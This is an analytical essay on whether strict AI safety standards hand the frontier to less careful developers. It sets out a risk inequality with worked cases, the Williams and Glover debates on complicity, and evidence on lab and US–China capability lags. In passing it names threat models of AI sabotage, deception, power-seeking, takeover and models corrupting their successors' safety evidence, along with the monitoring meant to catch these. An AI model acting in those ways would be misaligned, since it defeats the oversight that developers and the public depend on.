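# Whether demanding unattainable safety standards cedes frontier AI to less careful developers

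## The argument and the standards it is about

Some people hold that nobody should build the most capable AI systems until they can show, to a rigorous standard, that the systems are safe. An old reply is that developers who accept this demand will stop when they find they cannot meet it, while those who reject it will carry on. The least careful developers would then build the most powerful systems, and the world would be less safe than if nobody had made the demand.

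Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the companies that do this work. Developers differ in how much risk their systems would carry, so "careful" and "less careful" are matters of degree. The argument that unattainable standards cede the frontier to less careful developers suits any company that wants to keep building, and some of the people who state it most clearly work for such companies.

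A rigorous standard requires a developer to show that the risk of catastrophe is low, in absolute terms, before it trains or releases a system. Showing that a rival's system is worse is not enough. Developers usually meet such a standard with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, recommends standards of this type for the whole industry. For example, once AI systems have wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity for deceit, a developer should make a strong argument that they will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The evidence might include tests showing that the models cannot sabotage work unnoticed, or monitoring of what they do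 inside the company. Anthropic gives no fixed list of sufficient tests and protections because it does not think anyone can write one yet, and it concedes that two developers may judge the same evidence very differently.

### Why some people ask for something close to proof

Computer security specialists favor the security mindset, the habit of assuming that someone or something will find every weakness in a system, including those its designers never thought of. They distrust the method of most software companies, which test a product until the obvious faults are gone, release it, and repair the rest as customers complain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the security mindset to AI in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), an invented conversation between a philanthropist, Amber, and a security professional, Coral.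 MIRI is a non-profit that depends on donors who share its worry about advanced AI, so it too has a stake in the dispute.

Coral considers a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, and so can receive 2^8,000 different inputs, or about 10^2,400. If 10^100 of these make it misbehave, a random input has roughly a 1 in 10^2,300 chance of being one of them, and a billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe. An intelligent attacker who understands the program may still find one. Years of ordinary use without trouble are therefore weak evidence of safety once something is searching for the inputs that make the program fail. Yudkowsky argues that the search itself is dangerous, even without malice, and a capable AI system that pursues a goal is also searching.

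The remedy is to rely on fewer assumptions. A merely cautious programmer encrypts the file of users' passwords and hides the key elsewhere on the machine. Someone with the security mindset notices that a thief might trick the machine into recovering the passwords, and so stores only a scrambled form that lets the machine check a password without being able to reconstruct it. Yudkowsky wants AI designers to take the same approach. He thinks a system should halt after a set amount of improvement and wait until a person has checked it, so that designers don't have to rely on a guess about how fast it might improve itself overnight.

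Developers would not need near-proof of safety if they could learn from their failures. Coral accepts, in a second dialogue, that fixing faults as they appear is sensible for software that destroys nothing important when it breaks. People who want a rigorous standard think frontier AI is different, because the first serious failure may be irreversible. A developer cannot recall a stolen model. A system that corrupted the training of its successors, or the evidence about their safety, could leave developers unable to notice that anything had gone wrong. Under those conditions, developers have to make the case for safety before they run the experiment.

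People dispute how far the comparison with computer security holds. Security engineers know that attackers exist, whereas nobody knows how hard a future model will search for gaps in the limits its developers set. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also rejects the idea that building AI carries fixed odds of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems and on whether they will hold one back. If he is right, careful development can reduce the risk considerably even when it falls well short of proving a system safe.

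### Three senses of "unattainable"

An unattainable standard is one that developers cannot meet at all, or cannot meet by the time rivals build the same system. People who call a standard unattainable may mean that it is impossible to meet in principle, impossible to meet in the time available, or possible to meet only if a developer stops development. These three claims call for different answers.

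In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted that anyone could build a provably safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, and came close to claiming that it was impossible in principle. He argued that a proof about a program applies to a real machine only under assumptions about physics, which physicists revise, and that nobody had turned "safe" or "friendly" into a goal precise enough for a theorem. He also suspected that general intelligence on affordable hardware requires some basic unpredictability. The one design of his own that he thought might permit a proof needed far too much computing power to run. These objections to a mathematical guarantee have less force against a safety case, which has to show only that the risk is low.

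Protecting model weights from theft is a more concrete example that involves all three senses. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they encode what it can do. Whoever steals them needs little more than computing power to run the model, and can ignore the developer's safeguards. The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and described five security levels. The lowest, SL1, can probably keep out amateurs. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, and SL5 to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. To reach SL5, a developer would, among other things, keep stored weights on a completely isolated network, protect them with eight independent layers of security, and buy any hardware and software it could not make itself only from extremely reliable suppliers.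 RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. It did not say that every frontier model needs this protection. In *Security*, a talk posted online by the research organisation FAR.AI after RAND's report, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3.

RAND's experts disagreed about why the top level was out of reach, and even about whether anyone needed it. Some said no system could ever seriously hinder the strongest states, which would make the top level impossible in principle. Others thought the SL3 measures would already keep everyone out. RAND itself treated the obstacle largely as one of time and development, because some of the top-level measures did not exist yet and some could take years to put in place.

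Work since then supports that reading, with reservations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a set of draft requirements written for a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of a thousand people, years to work and up to a billion dollars. Developers would have to start early on buildings and on chips with the right security features, since neither can be added at short notice. Parts of the plan also depend on research that may not succeed, such as reliable detection of malicious material in training data. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote the draft mainly for a company close to automating AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. If both schedules hold, the protection will arrive around the time it is needed, or later.

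The same draft shows how the protection would restrict developers. Each store of weights has to sit in a single building behind a deliberately narrow connection, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may rule out training a model across several distant sites, at least as companies do it now. Companies also have a weak incentive to add such protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that each further layer of security costs a company more, while much of the benefit goes to society at large.

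Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within about two years its models would need protection against state-backed attackers. Holden Karnofsky, who works for Anthropic and led the 2026 rewriting of its policy, saw no plausible way to provide that protection in that time except to pause development, perhaps for years, or to restrict the use of the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. On his account, Anthropic could meet the standard, but only by giving up its place at the frontier.

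How hard a security standard is to meet depends partly on who else accepts it. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4, one level below RAND's highest, and bases that requirement on the strongest plausible attackers who are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to guard against theft by one another, so each would have fewer attackers to plan for as more joined. A level of security that one company cannot reach alone might therefore be more than it needs under a general agreement.

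Karnofsky is less sure that anyone can show in advance that superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than people, pose very low risk. Such a system might seek power for ends its developers never intended. Some of the dangers may appear only in very advanced systems, which leaves researchers little to study beforehand, and much of the present research is exploratory. He thinks there is a real chance that researchers will come to understand the problem well, possibly because AI speeds up their work, and also a real chance that developers will have nothing better than an educated guess when they must decide. Theft of weights is a more familiar kind of engineering problem, with known attackers and a list of countermeasures, whereas nobody knows whether evidence that a superintelligent system is safe is a few years away or unobtainable.

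What a defender of the standard has to defend depends on what "unattainable" means. If no developer could ever meet the standard, it amounts to a permanent ban. If developers need more time, it amounts to a delay, and the question is whether rivals would use that delay to overtake them. If meeting it means giving up the frontier, the problem is that one company would do so while its competitors refused, and a rule that applied to all of them would remove much of the objection.

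### Where the argument comes from

The parts of this argument are older than the companies that now use it. In his 2010 post, Goertzel attacked the claim that building advanced AGI without a design for provable safety would very probably end the human race. He called this the "Scary Idea" of the Singularity Institute, which was later renamed MIRI. Goertzel had a stake in the question because he was building an AGI system himself, and the institute had once helped fund it. He thought the proof was probably unobtainable and was certain that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress. He also worried that "nasty people" might take early systems and rush ahead to a superhuman one. But he did not combine these points to argue that careful builders who waited would lose to careless ones. He objected to waiting because people would die whom AGI could have saved. Luke Muehlhauser,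 then the institute's executive director, opened *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) with a list of points on which he and Goertzel seemed to agree, including that people were unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily.

The fear of being overtaken is explicit in Yudkowsky's second dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017). Amber has invested in a company that makes trading drones, and its head, Mr. Topaz, will not slow down for security because competitors might reach the market first. Coral answers that a secure version of a new kind of system takes at least 50% longer to build, or two years longer, whichever is less. A careless team that needs two years would finish a year ahead of an equally able careful one, and Coral calls this estimate very optimistic. Better tools would not close the gap if everyone had them, because a team could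 still work faster with them by being less careful. Amber concludes that she should find investors for a safer rival, which is close to the reasoning that safety-minded AI companies later gave for their own existence. Coral objects that the investors would probably choose another Mr. Topaz, that the extra competition would make things harder for anyone building securely, and that the original company might rush even more. Coral also thinks that small improvements are worth almost nothing to a project whose chances are already hopeless.

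Anthropic took Amber's side. Lawfare quotes the company describing itself as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. By September 2026, AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own and were asking governments and rivals for restraint across the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 30 November, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed training its latest model over safety concerns.

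Anthropic had already put the argument into its own rules. The version of its policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 no longer commits it to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others moved ahead without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

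## The argument step by step, with numbers

Anthropic's policy contains a short version of the argument. The full version has six premises, and a critic may reject one and still accept the other five.

1. Developers cannot meet the rigorous standard before their rivals could build the same system.
2. A developer that accepts the standard will therefore stop.
3. Others will carry on and build comparable systems at about the same time (the replacement premise).
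4. Those others will carry clearly more risk than the careful developer would have, even though it misses the standard too (the difference premise).
5. By staying, the careful developer does not add more risk through acceleration, the speeding up of the whole field by one more strong competitor, than it removes.
6. Its stopping would not make a general halt much likelier.

If all six premises hold, the world is at less risk when the careful developer stays than when it stops, though the remaining risk may still be very large. To conclude that the developer is morally permitted to build a system that fails the standard, we also need a seventh premise, which is that reducing the total risk justifies creating some of it oneself.

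### Which premise each objection attacks

Someone who expects safety research to mature quickly can reject premise 1, in which case the careful developer meets the standard and continues. But for superintelligence, even some people inside the companies accept the premise. One is Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who went to Anthropic after almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that no developer, Anthropic included, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence at a level of risk that a prudent civilization would accept. He described the best plan he knows of as either getting lucky or having less capable AI systems solve the problem in time.

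Premise 2 is weaker than it looks, because a developer can accept a standard and later drop it. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy and warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. A developer that uses such a provision keeps developing, so it cedes nothing to rivals, but the standard it dropped no longer protects anyone.

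A blunt objection to the replacement premise comes from *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, on the online forum LessWrong. Samin replied "Nope" to the statement that AGI is coming whether you like it or not. He argued that if all eight billion people knew what many of the forum's users know, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not develop what they want to develop. But the premise is only that rivals would carry on if one company stopped tomorrow, and a person can believe that while also believing that an informed public would stop them all. A more direct objection is that other companies mostly follow the leaders, so losing one leader would slow everyone. The strength of this objection depends on how far behind the others are.

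Samin also asked what difference it makes whether an AI system built by OpenAI or one built by Anthropic kills you, and what good it does if Anthropic's does so a bit earlier. The first question challenges the difference premise. Defenders can reply that they are comparing how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe, but the smaller that difference is, the weaker the reply. The second question, about timing, challenges premise 5. Carlsmith takes this concern seriously and counts faster timelines and a more intense race as marks against Anthropic. He still judges the company a net benefit, without much confidence, partly because he feels worse when he imagines the field without it. He adds that this thought experiment requires imagining what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

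Critics who reject premise 6 think a company could change things by stopping. They expect that closing a business worth billions for fear of human extinction would frighten the public and unsettle rivals' staff. Another objection is moral: nobody may build such a system, whatever others do. This objection denies premise 7 but does not dispute the first six.

### The inequality

A few lines of algebra show how the premises depend on one another. Suppose that "risk" means the probability of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and that "leading" means building the decisive system first. Let

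- l be the risk if a less careful developer leads,
- c the risk if the careful developer leads,
- p the chance that the careful developer leads if it stays,
- a the risk it adds by acceleration,
- q the extra chance of a general halt if it stops, and
- s the risk that remains after such a halt.

If the careful developer stays, it leads with probability p and someone less careful leads otherwise, so the total risk is

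pc + (1 − p)l + a.

If it stops, there is a general halt with probability q, and otherwise a less careful developer leads:

qs + (1 − q)l.

Staying is better when the first total is smaller than the second, which reduces to

p(l − c) − a > q(l − s).

The left side is what the careful developer gains by perhaps leading, minus the harm it does by speeding everyone up. The right side is what the world would gain from the extra chance of a halt. The difference premise is that l − c is large, premise 5 concerns a, and premise 6 is that q is small. The replacement premise enters through the formula for stopping, which keeps the risk without a halt at the full l. If the careful developer's exit gave rivals time that they used to become safer, that risk would be lower than l.

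The risk from the careful developer's own system, c, affects the inequality only through its comparison with l. A critic who says that c is far too high for anyone to accept may be right, but this doesn't refute the inequality. The critic is either disputing the moral premise or making a point about how much a halt would be worth.

### Three worked cases

All three cases use p = 0.4, a = 0.01 and s = 0.05. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The first case takes l and c from an online discussion of Anthropic, where someone supposed an employee might put the risk at 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and 30% if another company does.

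| Case | l | c | Risk if it stays | Risk if it stops and q = 0 | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | 30% | 15% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Narrow gap | 30% | 28% | 30.2% | 30% | None: staying already loses |
| Disaster nearly certain | 99% | 95% | 98.4% | 99% | About 0.6% |

In the first case, the careful developer halves the risk if it leads. It has a 40% chance of leading, so it removes 6 percentage points of risk on average but adds 1 by speeding up development, for a net reduction of 5. A halt would remove 25 points. Stopping is therefore better only if it raises the chance of a halt by more than 20 percentage points, and few people would expect that much from one company's decision. Someone with these beliefs will find the case for staying almost obvious, and may suspect that critics care more about avoiding complicity than about the outcome.

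Only c changes in the second case. A careful developer that is 2 points safer removes 0.8 points on average, which is less than the 1 point it adds. To cancel out its own acceleration, it would need an even chance of leading. People who hold this view don't need to explain how a halt might come about. They think today's methods for making AI safe differ too little between companies for anyone's good intentions to matter much, and they see "someone worse would do it" as an excuse. The defender with the first set of beliefs and the critic with the second can agree about the replacement premise, acceleration and the danger from rivals, and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about c.

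The third case describes people who think that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will almost certainly lose control of it. The gap here is 4 points, twice that of the second case, and the chance of survival is five times as high if the careful developer leads (5% against 1%). Staying lowers the total risk by 0.6 points, but a halt would lower it by 94, so stopping becomes the better choice at a break-even of about 0.6%. These critics can therefore agree that Anthropic is safer than its rivals and still think it should stop.

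In the same case, critics tend to overlook the possibility that staying raises the chance of a halt. Carlsmith lists things that a frontier company is well placed to do, such as sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting suitable regulation, and he observes that many of them promote restraint. So q has to be a net figure, and it could be negative. With the third case's numbers, each percentage point of q changes the risk by 0.94 points, up or down, which is more than everything else the careful developer achieves by staying. A convinced pessimist should therefore care much less about which company trains its models more carefully than about whether a company has more influence on governments and rivals from inside the race or after leaving it.

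The first case is also less secure than its 20% break-even suggests. Participants in the same online discussion objected that the difference between 15% and 30% overstates what Anthropic could achieve, since it might not be first and other companies would build AGI afterwards anyway. The factor p already accounts for the chance that it isn't first. To account for the later companies, suppose they add a further 10% risk to any world that survives the leader's AGI, whoever the leader is. Then l rises to 37% and c to 23.5%, and the break-even falls to about 14%. A delay matters more. If the careful developer's exit slowed the field enough to cut the eventual leader's risk from 30% to 25%, stopping would do as well as staying even with no chance of a halt.

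Published estimates of the risk vary widely. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% in the most favorable of five scenarios and at 75% in the least favorable, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort to prevent it. The scenarios differ in how much support safety work receives and are not a ranking of companies, so using them here gives only a rough check. Setting l to 75% and s to 7%, while keeping the first case's 15-point gap between developers, lowers the break-even from 20% to about 7%. A fixed advantage in carefulness matters less, relative to even a small chance of a halt, when the default outcome is worse.

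Some benefits of staying do not depend on leading. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic also argues that a company that fell behind would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". If rivals adopt that research, their systems become safer even when they win. In the inequality, this benefit would reduce *a*, possibly below zero, which would reverse the conclusion in the narrow-gap case.

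### From "less risk" to "may build"

Even if the inequality favors staying, the developer would still be building something that it estimates has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Carlsmith does not think the ordinary benefits of advanced AI, such as medical and economic ones, justify the risk of developing superintelligence today. He thinks the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it anyway, and he notes that people can misuse this appeal, for example when they simply want to be part of the action. The moral case for staying therefore depends on a form of reasoning that philosophers have distrusted for decades.

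The best-known example comes from Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George, a chemist with a new doctorate, has poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such research, but the older chemist says that the laboratory will continue without him, and that the post will go to someone with no scruples who would probably pursue the work with greater zeal. The replacement premise and the difference premise are thus true by stipulation, and George's family also needs the money.

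A utilitarian, who judges an act by the total well-being it produces, will think it obvious that George should take the job. Williams thought this answer was wrong. Utilitarians have to hold people just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, but Williams replied that each of us is specially responsible for our own acts. George's refusal would leave the job open to the zealous chemist, but it would not make him do anything. George's opposition to these weapons may also be one of the commitments around which he has built his life. Williams argued that demanding he set it aside, because other people's plans have changed which act produces the most well-being, attacks his integrity in the literal sense by separating his actions from his convictions.

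Williams did not think this settled every such case. In his other example, Jim, a botanist, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one, and the villagers beg him to accept. Williams supposed that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but he denied that the answer is obvious or that the number of deaths is all that matters. He suggested it may matter that the people at risk are real and present.

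A careful AI developer can claim to resemble Jim more than George. It hopes to lower the odds of death for people its rivals already endanger, and the same eight billion people are at risk whoever leads. If the premises are true, each of them is safer when the developer stays in the race. But the villagers know their situation and have asked for Jim's help, while most of the public has never been asked. The public also has a third option beyond the two the villagers face, which is that nobody builds the system for now, and many people might choose it.

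Williams warned that examples like his arbitrarily restrict the alternatives and hide how the agent came to be in the situation. Both warnings apply to AI companies. Unlike Jim, who reached the square by accident, frontier developers helped create the race they are now responding to. Carlsmith agrees that Anthropic's researchers meaningfully helped accelerate capabilities, and he mentions Amodei's work on OpenAI's early GPT language models, which predate Anthropic.

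Critics on LessWrong put the moral objection more harshly. They say that if several people plan to murder Bob, you still may not try to murder him yourself, even by a method slightly less likely to succeed. They argue that building a machine that may kill everyone is wrong for the same reason, even if others are building one too. One defender of companies like Anthropic replied that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. A critic answered that operating without consent is wrong even when the odds favor the operation.

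The disagreement is clearer in that exchange than in the murder analogy. A murderer intends the death, whereas a developer hopes to avoid one, so building the technology is more like imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it. The critic allowed that continuing to build might be only morally murky if a company loudly told the public that its product could end the world, asked governments to shut down the whole industry, and lobbied seriously for that. Another participant explained this exception as something like a request for consent. Speaking for himself, Carlsmith partly meets the condition. He writes that the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person, and that he supports efforts to prevent it. Anthropic has not asked for its own industry to be shut down.

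### The consequentialist answer

Consequentialists, including utilitarians, hold that whether an act is right depends on its outcomes, so they accept the seventh premise. On their view, if staying lowers the total risk, the developer may stay, and on the strictest version it must. *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (Glover, 1975) is the classic defense of this position, and its main example is again a scientist considering work on chemical weapons. Glover thought the scientist's excuse was often false in practice, though hard to refute in principle.

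Glover argued that the retort "what if everyone did that?" does not defeat this argument. A full description of the scientist's situation includes the fact that someone equally qualified would take the job if he refused, and the question then leads to the same answer as asking about his act alone. If the description leaves out what others would do, the question can lead to disaster. A state in a balance of terror might conclude that it should disarm, since all would be well if everyone did, and then be destroyed because nobody else had. Carlsmith considers a modern version of the retort, which says that a developer should follow the policy it wants everyone in the race to follow. He hesitates to accept it because some competitors say they will charge ahead whatever anyone else does, so the developer cannot treat its own choice as a choice for everyone.

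A fuller account of the consequences often does defeat the excuse. If the scientist refuses, he can look for more useful work, while the person who takes his place might not have done anything useful otherwise. His refusal may also lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. If he accepts and plans to work slowly, he will have to live with constant deceit, which may spread to the rest of his life. Sometimes one refusal also encourages others, which encourage still more. Glover called such effects spirals and compared them to a run on a currency, in which each sale lowers confidence and leads to more sales. He admitted that nobody can say in advance where a spiral begins or how fast it grows.

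Most of these side effects fit into the inequality. Influence and spirals are part of q. If the careful developer stays, the world loses the useful work its staff could do elsewhere, so the value of that work should be subtracted from the left side. The effect on character affects c, since a company that joins a race intending to be careful may become less careful as the race goes on. Carlsmith is wary of any hope that depends on Anthropic acting well when doing so would cripple its business.

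The argument also depends on how prominent the person or company is. Glover remarked that it might make an enormous difference if someone like Bertrand Russell, then the most famous British philosopher, broke with what everyone else was doing, whereas few people would notice an obscure scientist. Williams likewise thought George was not a public enough figure to set a precedent. A leading AI company is prominent enough to set one, so the consequentialist case for staying is harder to make for Anthropic or OpenAI than it was for George. The evidence on whether anyone would follow has to come from what rivals do when a company holds back.

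Another of Glover's arguments bears on acceleration. He imagined a hundred hungry bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, and each bandit concludes that he has done no harm, yet all the bowls are empty. Glover used this example to support a principle of divisibility, which holds that someone who contributes an unnoticeable part of a harm is responsible for a fraction of it. By this principle, a developer cannot set a at zero just because one more competitor hardly changes the pace.

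Glover thought one should accept the excuse and do the act if the side effects, once all counted, still favor it. He rejected what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after a line Solzhenitsyn quoted in his Nobel lecture: let the lie come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. Glover argued that a person who gives this principle too much weight keeps their own hands clean while other people suffer for it. He told Dostoevsky's story of a wicked old woman whose only gift to a beggar was an onion. An angel uses the onion to pull her out of a lake of fire, but it breaks when she kicks away the other sinners who catch hold of her, because the onion is hers.

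Glover argued against Williams that people can discount some of their moral feelings without losing their integrity. An atheist brought up to attend church may feel guilty for staying in bed on Sunday, and is right to ignore the guilt. Glover also thought that the principle depends on a doubtful distinction between doing harm and knowingly letting it happen. If Jim said that he could not bring himself to shoot, Glover would think that a splendid trait had too strong a hold on him. If Jim said that he had read an article by Williams and must preserve his integrity even though nineteen more people would die, Glover would apply the story of the onion. Philosophers still disagree about this. Venkatesh defends utilitarianism against Williams's integrity objection in a doctoral thesis, *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons*, but acknowledges that philosophers today widely reject the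 theory, largely because of a few influential objections.

Glover's last conclusion, and the most awkward for AI companies, is that people who rightly accept the excuse should sometimes not say so in public. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, explains that if everyone believed otherwise wrong acts were fine when they made no difference, people would rationalize all sorts of terrible behavior. AI developers have published the excuse, and any of them can use it, because each can regard itself as the careful one. A company that estimates l − c is comparing itself with its competitors and has a large financial stake in the result. In the first worked case, if the careful developer's true risk were 25% instead of the 15% it believed, the break-even would fall from 20% to 4%. A consequentialist has to allow for that error before relying on the answer,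 and needs some assurance that the developer would change course if the answer changed. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would.

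## Would less careful developers reach the frontier anyway?

People often defend the replacement premise with the weaker claim that someone will build advanced AI eventually. That claim can be true even if no rival would build a comparable system at about the same time, in which case the careful developer would lose very little by pausing.

Suppose that the nearest less careful rival is g months behind, that the careful developer pauses for d months, and that the rival moves during the pause at a fraction k of its usual speed. When the pause ends, the careful developer's lead, in months of progress, is

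g − kd.

A careful developer that pauses loses its lead only if a rival can catch up before the pause ends. If the rival is twenty years behind and works at full speed, a one-year pause shortens the lead to nineteen years, though somebody will still build the system eventually. The same pause would leave the careful developer nine months behind a rival that had trailed by three months.

If a developer stops for good, rivals catch up after g/k months, so the premise that they would reach the frontier anyway is true if it only means "eventually". But the world gains some time, which in the first worked case above could be worth as much as the developer staying at the frontier.

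### How close the rivals are

Amodei wrote in his November essay that frontier companies in the United States are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He has an incentive to describe the gaps as narrow, since that makes a short delay look like a large sacrifice, but outside measurements are broadly consistent with his claim.

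The research organization Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3. Less than seven weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 161.0. The margins of error are several points wide, so the two were effectively level. If either company had stopped developing models that summer, the other would already have been at the frontier.

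Other American developers were further back. Elon Musk's xAI, which critics often accuse of carelessness, released Grok 4 in July 2025, matching OpenAI's o3 about three months after o3's release. xAI's Grok 4.3, from April 2026, scored slightly below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released more than eight months earlier. If a careful developer is replaced, its replacement is likely to be the next most capable developer, which may not be the least careful.

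Chinese developers are also further behind, though estimates of the lag differ. On Epoch AI's index, they trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, ranging from 4 to 14 months. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared more recent Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 from June 2026, with closed frontier models, which customers can use but not download. According to NDTV, it found that the Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A US government evaluation in May 2026 apparently found a longer and growing lag, judging by the title of an online discussion about it, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported on 27 November that the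 lag might reach nine months.

Reports that China has almost caught up tend to give the gap as a percentage difference in performance. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. These percentages don't convert into months. If the best model answers 97% of the questions on a test and its rival answers 94%, the rival may still need half a year to make up the difference. A gap in scores can also shrink simply because both models are nearing the maximum score.

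Estimates of the lag in months depend on the method used. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January. But Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. The estimates differ partly because developers release models at intervals and the scores rarely match, as the pseudonymous author scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* An analyst who pairs a follower with the leading model that scores just above it will get a shorter lag than one who pairs it with the leading model just below. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both groups and compare those.

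The true lag may be longer than the index suggests, because a leader may have a stronger model that it hasn't released, and a follower may have tuned its model to public tests. One participant in the discussion of the US evaluation took the result as a sign that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had tuned its model this way. The same participant also offered a reading less charitable to the US government, in which it reports that American models do best on tests that only it can run.

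A reasonable estimate of the American lead over Chinese developers in 2026 is four to nine months. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, a six-month pause by the whole American industry would use up most or all of that lead. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November, would use up at most six weeks of it. The competitive risk to a single American company that pauses comes from other American companies.

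The lag is surprisingly short given how little computing power China has. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of the largest Chinese AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the machines inside could draw, and used chip sales to estimate which chips were there. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000), about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect the Chinese site to stay far behind until at least 2028. The shortage is nationwide, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. They think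 US export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up.

### What followers take from leaders

The lag may be short because followers don't have to discover everything themselves. They can read published methods, hire a leader's staff, train their own models on the outputs of a leader's model (distillation), or steal the weights. If they depend heavily on these sources, k is well below 1, and a leader's pause slows its followers too.

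If the leading developer pauses, published methods and the skills of its staff remain available to others. The pause may even speed up its rivals, because researchers who want to keep building will leave and join them. There is little evidence on how much knowledge moves between countries through researchers who move. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, wrote that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017. That could mean that fewer people take American methods home, or that other countries keep more of their best researchers.

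Distillation and theft give a follower some or all of the abilities of the leader's latest model, but none beyond them. A follower that relied on them would slow down as it caught up with a leader that had stopped. Two writers suggest that distillation matters, though neither measured its effect. Ahmed lists a crackdown on it, along with export controls, among the causes of China's growing lag. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that Chinese companies had begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation harder.

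In the comments on Sharpe's (2025) essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Carl Shulman, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, warned that a slowdown by the United States alone would tighten the race and leave less slack for safety work when it matters most. Another commenter, Larks, described three ways this could be wrong. The other country might gain a large enough lead to have more slack than anyone had before. It might feel less hurried and pause as well. Or it might slow down because it had been copying American models and smuggling in American chips. Shulman thought the first two unlikely. He saw some truth in the third, but expected the other country to close the gap anyway, with most of its slowdown coming early, when it does less good.

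Shulman's answer implies that k is below 1 but well above zero. The exact value can determine who leads after a pause. A leader with a seven-month lead that pauses for a year ends up five months behind if followers keep their full speed (k = 1), but one month ahead if they drop to half speed (k = 0.5).

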